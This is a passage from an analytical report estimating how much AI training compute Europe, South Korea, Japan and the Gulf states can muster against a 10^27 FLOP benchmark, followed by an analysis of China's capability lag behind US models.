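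|---|---|---|---|
| Large 4 cluster, France, 10 MW | Operating | 9,500 | 8.3 years |
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, 44 MW | Funded, due in late 2026 | 34,500 | 2.3 years |
| Borlänge, Sweden, 23 MW | Funded, due in 2027 | About 21,000 | 3.7 years |
| 200 MW by the end of 2027 | Announced target | 160,000 to 190,000 | 5 to 6 months |
| 1 GW by 2030 | Announced target | 780,000 to 930,000 | About a month |

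The Bruyères-le-Châtel site will add the most to European training capacity in the near term. Mistral borrowed €723 million from seven banks to equip it with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure*. If Mistral used all of them to train one model for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run would take about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. That would be five times the largest estimate for any earlier Mistral run, but a ninth of 10^27.

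Mistral's target of 200 megawatts for 2027 looks ambitious. Its two named sites total 67 megawatts, according to IO+'s *Microsoft and Mistral deepen ties for European AI sovereignty* (July 2026). The Borlänge site costs €1.2 billion for 23 megawatts. At the same price per megawatt, the remaining 133 megawatts would cost about €7 billion, more than twice what Mistral raised in its Series D.

Mistral is raising part of the money by selling "European Compute Units", under which customers commit for around five years, with no early exit, to buy computing capacity that Mistral will build later. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, names five large buyers, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French state institution Caisse des Dépôts. ASML also led Mistral's Series C, so its order is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unconnected company.

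These contracts help Mistral borrow, but they also commit its future chips to customers' work. Microsoft (2026) has committed billions of dollars to use part of Mistral's European capacity, which will include thousands of Rubin chips. If Mistral reached 200 megawatts and kept half for its own research, a 10^27 FLOP run would take 10 to 12 months, longer than the nine-month limit for a competitive model. The run would also have to be split across several sites.

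### Electricity and sites

Halil Mirakhmedov, chief executive of the data-centre company SWI Compute, calls energy the main bottleneck for European AI infrastructure (SWI Compute, 2026). His company sells access to sites with power connections, so it has an interest in saying so. Its announcement also says that existing capacity has gone first to large cloud companies and leading AI laboratories because they can sign long contracts, which makes the shortage one of capital as much as of electricity.

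A cluster for a nine-month run would need roughly 115 to 135 megawatts with Blackwell or Rubin chips, and the electricity would cost about €120 million at an assumed 15 euro cents per kilowatt-hour. Sesterce, a French infrastructure company, plans a 200-megawatt campus at a former paper mill in Finland and a later expansion to 600 megawatts. Helsinki Times' *French firm Sesterce plans €10 billion AI data centre in Finland* reports that the company has already signed a customer, which its chief executive describes as one of the world's two leading AI laboratories. Europe evidently has sites with enough power, but European developers have to outbid American companies for them.

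### Other European developers

The next-largest documented European language model is Apertus, which two Swiss technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released in September 2025. They trained its 70 billion parameters, all active, on 15 trillion tokens, for a total of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. They used up to 4,096 of the more than 10,000 Nvidia chips in Alps, Switzerland's national supercomputer.

Some European start-ups have raised large sums for other kinds of AI. XYZ reports that AMI Labs, a French company building models of the physical world, raised about $1 billion, and that Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, raised $1.2 billion. Neither round would cover the cost of renting the compute for a 10^27 FLOP run, and neither company is trying to build a general language model at that scale.

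### Public supercomputers

JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, has been operating since 2025. It has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with the arithmetic speed of an H100. At 40% utilisation:

24,000 × (4 × 10^14) = 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^27 ÷ (9.6 × 10^18) ≈ 1.04 × 10^8 seconds, or 3.3 years

The whole machine could perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That would be enough for the largest European training run so far, but climate scientists, physicists and other users would have to give up access for that time.

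Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 of the same chips and would need more than 14 years for a 10^27 FLOP run. In January 2025 the British government set a target to expand its public AI computing power at least twentyfold by 2030. Twenty times Isambard-AI would be about 109,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly what a nine-month run requires. But the target covers a national network of machines with many users, and a run would need nearly all of those machines. Private capacity may arrive sooner. SWI Compute expects to open a British site with close to 7,000 Rubin chips by the end of 2027, about five times Isambard-AI's computing power.

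The EU also has a network of 19 "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers and technical help. JUPITER hosts one of them. The network is useful for smaller models, but no other machine in it is nearly as large as JUPITER.

### The planned gigafactories

In February 2025 the European Commission proposed AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If those were H100-class chips, one site could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in about 290 days at 40% utilisation. Blackwell chips would cut that to about 116 days, and Rubin chips to about 72.

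The call for bids, which opened in July 2026, sets lower minimums for the first phase. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* explains that they are multiples of the number of chips in Europe's most powerful AI factory. If that means JUPITER's 24,000, the requirements are as follows:

| Project | Phase | Chips | Run time with H100-class chips | Run time with Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
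| Smaller (up to four) | One | 24,000 | 3.3 years | 10 months |
| Smaller | Two | 72,000 | 13 months | 3.3 months |
| Larger (up to three) | One | Up to 48,000 | 20 months | 5 months |
| Larger | Two | 96,000 | 10 months | 2.5 months |

The rules call for the most advanced processors, so the last column is closer to what the Commission wants, but the budget may not cover that many chips. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports up to €10 billion of public money and a hoped-for €20 billion or more from private investors. If this money were divided in proportion to the EU's own contributions, each larger project would get about €6 billion. SWI Compute's order of more than 8,000 chips for about $1 billion suggests a price of around $125,000 per chip, excluding buildings. At that price, 96,000 chips would cost about €10 billion.

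At New Carlisle's cost per unit of computing power, €6 billion would buy about 138,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^27 FLOP run in seven months. The larger gigafactories could therefore support such a run even with far fewer than 96,000 Rubins.

Only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). That matches the EU's maximum contribution to the first phase, which is €100 million for each of four projects and €200 million for each of three. Bidding closed on 12 November 2026, and the Commission expects to choose winners by early 2027. Each site should open within 18 months of signing its contract, so most of the first-phase capacity is unlikely to be available before late 2028, and the second phase will come later.

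Chip supply should be a smaller problem. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to ensure that the winning consortia can get hardware. Europe still depends on American companies and on the US government continuing to allow the sales.

### Would a shared facility host a single run?

The gigafactories are supposed to serve companies of all sizes, universities and public authorities. The EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, and participating governments will jointly buy time on them. Eighteen governments have signed the agreement, and each will have researchers and companies that want access.

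The EU will contribute at most €1 billion to a larger project, and national governments are to match it, for a total of about $2.3 billion. At commercial rental prices, a single 10^27 FLOP run would cost 60% to 90% of that. Eighteen governments seem unlikely to agree to spend so much on one developer, especially if the most likely choice is a French company.

Switzerland trained Apertus on more than a third of the chips in a public computer, so one model can get that large a share of a public machine. But Switzerland was using its own computer for a national project, and the run took less than a hundredth of 10^27 FLOP.

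Newer chips would make sharing easier. A site with 100,000 Rubins could complete the run in about 290 days on a quarter of its chips, leaving the rest for other users. A commercial arrangement is more plausible, in which a developer such as Mistral could join a consortium or become its main tenant, and pay the private owners for a reserved part of the site. Public money would make the building cheaper to finance, but the developer would still need more than a billion dollars for the run. The rules also allow a gigafactory to spread across several locations or countries, which might win political support but would make pretraining on the whole facility much harder.

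Europe could avoid this problem by concentrating its money. The €10 billion of public funding would buy about 230,000 H100-equivalents at American prices, enough for a 10^27 FLOP run in just over four months. The EU has chosen instead to support up to seven sites.

### Google DeepMind and American data centres in Europe

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and many of the researchers behind Google's Gemini models work there. Epoch AI counts DeepMind's models under Google, which is the better choice for comparing access to computing power because Google owns DeepMind, supplies its chips and decides how many it gets. Counting the models by location would already place Britain among the leaders in training compute. A 10^27 FLOP run by DeepMind would show what an American company could do with British researchers, but it would not make a similar run easier for a British developer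 without Google's hardware.

The same reasoning applies to data centres. Google plans to invest at least €13 billion in Finland in 2027 and 2028 and has secured a claim on up to half of a nuclear plant's output, according to FW.MEDIA's *En Finlande, GOOGLE sécurise le nucléaire qui alimentera son développement dans l’IA* (2026). The chips there will add to Europe's share in any count by location, but Google will decide what they train. Sesterce's campus is a harder case because its owner is French, but if its unnamed customer is American and trains a model there, the run is still American.

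Who uses the chips is a better guide to whether compute counts as European than who owns them or where they are. A 10^27 FLOP run by Mistral would still count as European if Mistral rented an American company's data centre for it, and the part of Mistral's own capacity that Microsoft uses counts as American.

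## What could Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states train?

The largest known training run in Japan, South Korea or the Gulf states used about 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of 10^27. The clusters now operating in South Korea and Japan would each take more than four years to finish a 10^27 FLOP run. Two state-backed companies in the Gulf, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each have American permission to buy enough chips to finish the run in about 11 months.

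The table compares the largest known clusters and allocations with the 290,000 H100-equivalents needed for a 100-day run. It assumes 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, and counts a B200 (Nvidia's standard Blackwell chip) as 2.3 H100s, a GB300 as 2.5 and a Rubin as 4.

| Cluster or allocation | Status | H100-equivalents | Share of 290,000 | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHN Cloud, Seoul | Operating | 17,600 | 6% | 4.5 years |
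| Naver, South Korea | Operating | 9,200 | 3% | 8.6 years |
| Korean frontier programme | Proposed for 2027 | 40,000 | 14% | 2 years |
| SoftBank, Japan | Operating | 13,900 | 5% | 5.7 years |
| G42, UAE | Licensed | 87,500 | 30% | 11 months |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Licensed | 87,500 | 30% | 11 months |

### South Korea's model competition

In June 2025 the South Korean government launched a competition to build large AI models without relying on foreign ones. Teams that survive each round receive government-owned chips. The original goal was to reach about 95% of the performance of the world's best models, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks amid confusion*.

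The competition began with Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI. Naver Cloud and NC AI lost their places in January 2026. According to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*, the science ministry said Naver had adapted existing foreign models instead of training its own from scratch. Both companies declined to compete for a vacant place, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026), and the start-up Motif took the place.

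Motif lost its place in August, although its model had the best benchmark score of the four. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and Motif did worse with the expert judges and test users. The totals were 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif (Kim, 2026). The ministry plans to choose two finalists from the remaining three teams in February 2027.

All of their models are small by the standards of this comparison. The figures below cover pretraining only.

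| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom A.X K1 | 519 billion | 33 billion | About 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| SK Telecom A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Upstage Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 12 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| LG K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | Assumed | Assumed | About 1.7 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^24 |

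LG AI Research describes K-EXAONE 2.0 as the largest model developed in South Korea, but its announcement gives only the model's total parameter count. The compute estimate assumes that 4.8% to 6% of the parameters are active, as in the SK Telecom and Upstage models, and that LG trained it on 8 to 15 trillion tokens. Even the high end of the estimate is about 1/250 of 10^27 FLOP.

The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SK Telecom's training budget as about 70 days on 512 B200s. At full 16-bit speed, those chips could perform 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The token formula gives about 23% of that, which is an ordinary utilisation for a mixture-of-experts model, so SK Telecom's figure is consistent with the hardware.

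Compute limited SK Telecom more than data did. Its engineers had about 16.2 trillion tokens but only enough compute to train on half that many, so they filtered the data for quality and saved the hardest material for the later stages. The resulting model beat A.X K1 on benchmarks despite using about 18% less pretraining compute.

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a different way to save compute. Upstage copied 2.3% of the new model's parameters from the previous version and initialised the rest randomly. In a test on a slightly smaller model, this cut the tokens needed to reach a given training loss from 21.5 billion to 12.6 billion. The saving may shrink over a full run, because the test used only about a thousandth of the tokens that Upstage eventually trained on.

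The South Korean government raised its support from about 768 B200s to about 1,000 for the second half of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). These figures are probably per team, since SK Telecom alone had planned to use 512. A team with 1,000 B200s would need about 34 years for a 10^27 FLOP run.

### Where are the 260,000 Nvidia chips?

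Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply up to 260,000 chips to South Korea. The government, Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group would each get up to 50,000, and Naver Cloud would get 60,000, according to Economist Korea. Nvidia expected the country's total to rise from 65,000 to more than 300,000.

By November 2026 the South Korean government had secured about 21,000 of the 35,000 chips it plans to buy directly, measured in B200-equivalents. The other 14,000 are due by early 2027, and 15,000 more will come through a National AI Computing Center (양, *정부 "젠슨 황 사임에도 엔비디아 GPU 26만장 공급 예정대로"*, 2026). The science minister published these figures to calm fears about supply after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Nvidia has confirmed it will keep to the plan (The Korea Times, *Nvidia reaffirms planned GPU supply to S. Korea despite Huang's exit*, 2026).

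"Secured" may include chips that are still on order. The vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, said on 9 November that 10,000 government-funded chips had arrived and were in use, according to CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026). That is about 4% of the announced 260,000.

Many of those chips had been idle a few weeks earlier. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* reports that 51.8% of the 10,104 allocated chips were in use in September. The government had divided them among 215 projects, an average of 47 chips each. If one developer could use all 7,848 B200s and 2,256 H200s together, a 10^27 FLOP run would still take almost four years.

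The chips are also spread among several companies' data centres. In its first purchase, the government bought 13,000 chips for about 1.46 trillion won ($1.1 billion) through Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao (OECD, *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative*, 2026). NHN's Seoul data centre holds 7,656 Nvidia chips (한, *엔비디아 칩 7656장 열기, 물로 식힌다…NHN클라우드 'AI 심장' 가보니*, 2026). It is the largest Korean site in the table, but its chips serve many users. A second purchase, worth about 2 trillion won, will add 10,000 chips, some of them Rubins, through Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group (최, *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*, 2026).

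The companies are to get 210,000 of the plan's chips, but the total installed so far is not known. Naver already has a cluster of about 4,000 B200s. Its much larger "AI factory" is due to open with 55 megawatts in the first half of 2027, grow to 100 megawatts in the second half and reach 200 megawatts in 2028, according to VietnamPlus' *Naver và NVIDIA tăng tốc xây dựng “Nhà máy AI”* (2026).

With Blackwell or Rubin chips, 100 megawatts would support roughly 80,000 to 93,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^27 FLOP run in 10 to 12 months. At 200 megawatts, the run would take five or six months. But Naver is building the site to sell computing power to customers and expects its first revenue in early 2027. Using the whole site to train one model would mean giving up that revenue for months.

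Samsung, SK and Hyundai could each finish the run in a little over eight months with a full allocation of 50,000 B200s. Samsung and Hyundai have less reason to try, because Samsung's work with Nvidia centres on memory and chip factories, and Hyundai's on self-driving cars and robots (하, 2026, *국내 기업 6곳 ‘엔비디아 동맹’ AI두뇌 얻고 종속 관계 시험대*). SK is a more plausible candidate because it plans large AI data centres and already trains language models through SK Telecom.

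### The new frontier programme

South Korea's government has decided that its competition is too small and plans a separate programme from March 2027 to build a model that can compete with the best Chinese open models. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports a budget of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), with 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. Participating companies must match the government's investment.

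Ryu justified the change by saying that the gap with leading models had widened since Anthropic released Mythos in April. But in August he had said the gap was narrowing. The ministry's figures at the time showed the best Korean model 16 points behind the world leader on the Artificial Analysis index, down from 19 in January, according to 이 in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*.

The 10,000 Rubins would equal about 40,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and would need two years to complete a 10^27 FLOP run. In 8-bit arithmetic, where Rubins are 4.4 times as fast, the same chips could finish in about five and a half months at 40% utilisation, or 11 months at 20%. South Korea could therefore reach 10^27 FLOP with this programme alone if its engineers could keep a long 8-bit run stable and the developer used every chip for it.

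The budget seems high for 10,000 chips. At 390 million won ($290,000) each, it is almost twice the average in the government's 2026 purchase. The extra money may pay for buildings, power and several years of operation. Or the ministry may be counting a board with two Rubin processors as one chip, which would double the computing power. Matching investment from companies could double the computing power again, though the companies may pay for staff and data instead of hardware.

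The programme could choose its developer as early as February if parliament approves the budget in December (The Standard, *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*, 2026). The two finalists of the existing competition are due the same month, and Lee (*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, 2026) reports uncertainty about how the government will divide the work. Concentrating the chips on one developer would be a bigger change than the extra money, because earlier purchases were of a similar number of chips but spread them too thinly for a large run.

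### Has making memory helped Korean developers?

In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK Hynix had 50% of the world market for high-bandwidth memory by revenue and Samsung had 33%, according to *젠슨 황 “아스트라로 AGI 시대 도래”* (민, 2026).

This gives South Korea some bargaining power with Nvidia, which has said it will give the Korean government and companies priority when it allocates chips. But analysts reportedly see the two sides as dependent on each other, with Nvidia in the stronger position. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University's AI research institute, argues that Korean companies have little choice but to work with Nvidia, because getting chips at the right time is now a competitive advantage in itself.

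South Korean model developers have so far benefited little from the country's memory industry. SK Telecom belongs to the same group as the memory maker SK Hynix, yet it planned A.X K2 around only 512 B200s. Memory makers sell to the largest buyers of AI chips, which are mainly American. OpenAI used more chips to train GPT-6 Astra alone than Nvidia plans to supply to any one Korean company.

South Korea also has its own AI chip designers, such as FuriosaAI, which works with Upstage. Easy access to memory should give them an advantage over Huawei. But none of the three remaining teams is known to have pretrained its main model on Korean chips. The memory industry is more likely to help indirectly, if Samsung and SK spend some of their memory profits on large clusters at home.

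### Japan's models and public machines

Japan has several capable developers, but their documented training runs are as small as South Korea's. The National Institute of Informatics, a public research institute in Tokyo, released a model with 172 billion parameters, all of them active, in December 2024. Training it on about 2.1 trillion tokens took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company that also designs AI chips, trained its PLaMo-100B model on 2 trillion tokens, using about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

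Both projects had help from GENIAC, a programme that Japan's economy ministry started in 2024 to subsidise developers' computing costs. GENIAC supports many companies for limited periods, so it has been better at training engineers and producing specialised models than at paying for one very large run.

Sakana AI, which former Google researchers founded in Tokyo in 2023, has avoided large pretraining runs. It became known for combining existing models and for software that automates parts of research. In November 2025 it raised about 20 billion yen ($135 million), which would pay for less than a tenth of the chip rental for a 10^27 FLOP run.

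Japan's main public AI supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 H200s and has been in full operation since January 2025. It would need about 13 years to complete a 10^27 FLOP run, even if no one else used it.

The research institute RIKEN is working with Fujitsu and Nvidia on a far more powerful successor to Fugaku, Japan's best-known supercomputer, and expects it to start around 2030. The target is more than 600 × 10^18 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, but that figure assumes the machine skips zeros in the calculation, a shortcut that ordinary training seldom uses. Without the shortcut, the machine would be equivalent to about 150,000 H100s and could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in a little over six months, in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. Scientists in many other fields will also want to use it.

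### SoftBank at home and abroad

SoftBank has the largest known AI computing platform in Japan. In July 2025 its telecoms company said it had more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, including over 4,000 Blackwells, with a combined peak of 13.7 × 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 13,900 H100-equivalents. The chips are spread across systems built at different times, so a single pretraining run probably could not use all of them efficiently.

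SoftBank's AI subsidiary, SB Intuitions, has built a model with 460 billion parameters but has not published enough to calculate its training compute. If all the parameters were active and SB Intuitions trained the model on 2.1 trillion tokens, the number the National Institute of Informatics used for its own model, the run would have taken 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about 0.6% of 10^27. This would make it Japan's largest documented run.

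SoftBank is also converting a former Sharp display factory in Sakai, near Osaka, into a data centre. The site was due to open in 2026 with about 150 megawatts. Filled with Blackwell or Rubin chips, it could hold the equivalent of roughly 120,000 to 140,000 H100s, enough for a 10^27 FLOP run in seven or eight months. But SoftBank intends to sell much of this capacity to other companies, and the power connection does not show that it has bought the chips.

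A Japanese government plan could fill part of the site. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government would provide about 1 trillion yen (about $6.5 billion) over five years to a new company, backed by SoftBank, Preferred Networks and others, that would develop a trillion-parameter model. SoftBank reportedly planned to spend a further 2 trillion yen on data centres in Sakai and in Tomakomai, Hokkaido.

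A trillion parameters is a modest target in training compute. If 5% are active and the company trains the model on 30 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than 1% of 10^27 FLOP. At American prices, the $6.5 billion would buy about 130,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the minimum needed to reach 10^27 FLOP in nine months. But the government would spread the money over five years, and some of it would have to pay for staff, data and experiments.

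The parent company, SoftBank Group, has put far more into American AI. In 2025 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, including $10 billion from other investors, and completed the investment in December. It also took financial responsibility for Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. SoftBank's own $30 billion is more than four times the Japanese government's planned support for the new company, and would have bought about 600,000 H100-equivalents.

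SoftBank could therefore have paid for a 10^27 FLOP run in Japan, but it chose investments where it expected higher returns. Its stake in OpenAI gives it a share of the profits from models trained in the United States, but doesn't give Japanese developers control of the chips used to train them.

### Who will use the Gulf's data centres?

The most ambitious plan in the Gulf is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first large part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt project that G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle will operate. The partners scheduled the first 200 megawatts, a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the whole campus, for 2026.

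Those 200 megawatts would be enough for a 10^27 FLOP run in five or six months. But if OpenAI is the developer, the run would count as American, even though G42 would own the buildings.

The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to the UAE and Saudi Arabia since October 2023, partly because it feared that China would get the chips or access to them. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they meet American security and reporting requirements. Approval does not guarantee delivery, and it is not known how many chips either company has installed.

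G42 may eventually get many more chips. Under a framework that the American and Emirati governments agreed in May 2025, the UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centres in the country. If G42 received 100,000 Blackwells in a single year, it would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^27 FLOP run in under four months. No other non-American developer in these countries comes as close to the 290,000 requirement, but G42 would get these chips only if the American government kept issuing licences.

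Microsoft's chips in the UAE are better documented. The company said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there, or roughly 7,000 H100s, and licences for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. It uses the chips to offer its own and other companies' models to customers.

Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns, plans 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. Its first sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, were due to open in 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each. In November 2025 Humain and xAI announced a 500-megawatt data centre in the kingdom, one of the largest planned sites, mainly for xAI's use.

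Money is a smaller obstacle in the Gulf than in Europe or Japan. A cluster of 35,000 GB300s would cost about $4.4 billion at American prices, which Gulf sovereign wealth funds could easily afford. Gulf developers need American permission and a team that has trained models at a much larger scale than any of them has so far.

### Models from the Gulf

The Gulf's largest documented training run produced Metabrain, a 250-billion-parameter model that the oil company Saudi Aramco announced in 2024. Aramco said it trained the model on 7 trillion data points. If these were tokens and all the parameters are active, the run took about 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just above the 10^25 FLOP threshold for Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of large models, on which Metabrain is the only Saudi entry. Aramco has published little that would confirm the estimate.

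The UAE's developers have been more open. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in 2023 after training it on 3.5 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It rented up to 4,096 A100s from Amazon for the run. K2-V2, from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE vs K2-V2* scores K2-V2 at 14 and LG's first K-EXAONE at 22.

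G42's best-known models are the Arabic-English Jais series, which it develops with MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras. The largest version of Jais 2, released in December 2025, has 70 billion parameters. G42 would have had to train it on 24 trillion tokens just to reach 10^25 FLOP.

If G42 installed all 35,000 of its licensed GB300s and used them for one 100-day run at 40% utilisation, it could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That would be about 60 times the training compute of K2-V2, but less than that of Grok 3.

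## Does less compute mean weaker models?

So far, having less compute has put Chinese developers only months behind American ones. Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. Chinese developers have stayed this close with perhaps a tenth or a sixteenth of the leading American companies' compute.

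### How analysts measure the lag

The ECI puts models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues found the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

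The lag is the time between an American model's release and the release of the first Chinese model that matches it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 in March 2025, and an update of Alibaba's Qwen3 passed it four months later with 145.3. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 in April 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was still two points short of that in December. As scaling01 points out, the measured lag therefore varies with release dates, even if both countries are improving steadily. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI's range for the Qwen3 update is 141.9 to 148.4, so the update may not have matched Gemini 2.5 Pro.

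A single score also doesn't show what each model is good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that used images. The benchmarks test mathematics and reasoning more than other skills, and the index doesn't measure speed or price. Chinese models are often cheap, so a customer may prefer one even if it scores lower.

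Release dates probably make the American lead look smaller than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead for this reason, though that is one author's personal estimate.

### The lag in autumn 2026

The gap seems to have narrowed in the first half of 2026 and widened again in the autumn. According to NDTV, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index. By September it was ninth because American companies had released several stronger models, according to The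 Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 65 on that index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the gap arose because Artificial Analysis recently added benchmarks on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. The 18-point gap therefore cannot be compared with the smaller gaps from the summer, and it does not convert directly into a lag in months.

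Estimates of the lag in months have changed less. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI finding that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also forecasts that the lag could reach nine months. A joint American and British government assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

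Results on a single benchmark can differ greatly from the overall comparison. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* notes that Mythos was still well ahead on other measures.

The most misleading figure is probably the 2.7% gap that The Next Web (2026) takes from Stanford's AI Index. It compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the percentage means very little. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

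### Why a large compute gap produces a small lag

Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute. Ho and colleagues describe the relationship, for models trained with the same methods, as:

C = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k, based on three generations of Meta's Llama models, is 0.168. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units of capability on the original scale. The best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on that scale, so a tenfold compute advantage would produce a lead of about eight and a half months, close to the lag that Epoch AI measures.

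A sixteenfold advantage would produce a lead of about ten months by the same calculation. The answer depends on k, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the Llama generations, giving a lead of 7 to 12 months. Those models also came before reasoning models became common, and the relationship may have changed since.

The Institute for Progress estimated in August 2026 that a roughly tenfold compute advantage gave the United States a lead of about eight months. Its later estimate, which ChinaTalk describes, uses a sixteenfold advantage. The institute calculated from the past relationship between compute and capability that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but estimated that Chinese developers recover about six and a half of those months through distillation.

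If the institute is right, distillation helps Chinese developers about as much as four times the compute would. Halving the lead expected from a sixteenfold compute advantage leaves the lead expected from a fourfold one, since four is the square root of sixteen. But if a sixteenfold advantage produces a lead of only ten months, distillation can account for only about three months of the difference between the expected and actual leads.

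National totals may also overstate the gap between competing companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says OpenAI has 5% to 10% of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek has barely 1%, which is still a gap of at least fivefold.

### Do Chinese developers innovate faster?

A shortage of chips gives developers a strong reason to save compute, and Chinese developers have found important ways to save it. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the information a model keeps in memory about earlier text. Its GRPO method simplifies reinforcement learning by comparing each attempt with others at the same task, which removes the need for a second model to evaluate progress. A company with small training runs can also take more risks on unusual designs, because a failure wastes less compute.

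Epoch AI still doubts that compute-poor developers innovate faster overall. Testing new methods takes compute, and the leaders have more of it. Google and OpenAI developed the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), the scaling laws that predict the benefits of more compute, and reasoning models. The leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living.

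Talented researchers have mostly stayed in the United States. Qian, of the research organisation GovAI, cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, which found that 87 were still at one in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Chinese innovation helps explain why the lag isn't longer, but it is unlikely to make up for a tenfold compute gap, especially since DeepSeek publishes its best ideas and American companies can use them too.

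### Can they copy published methods?

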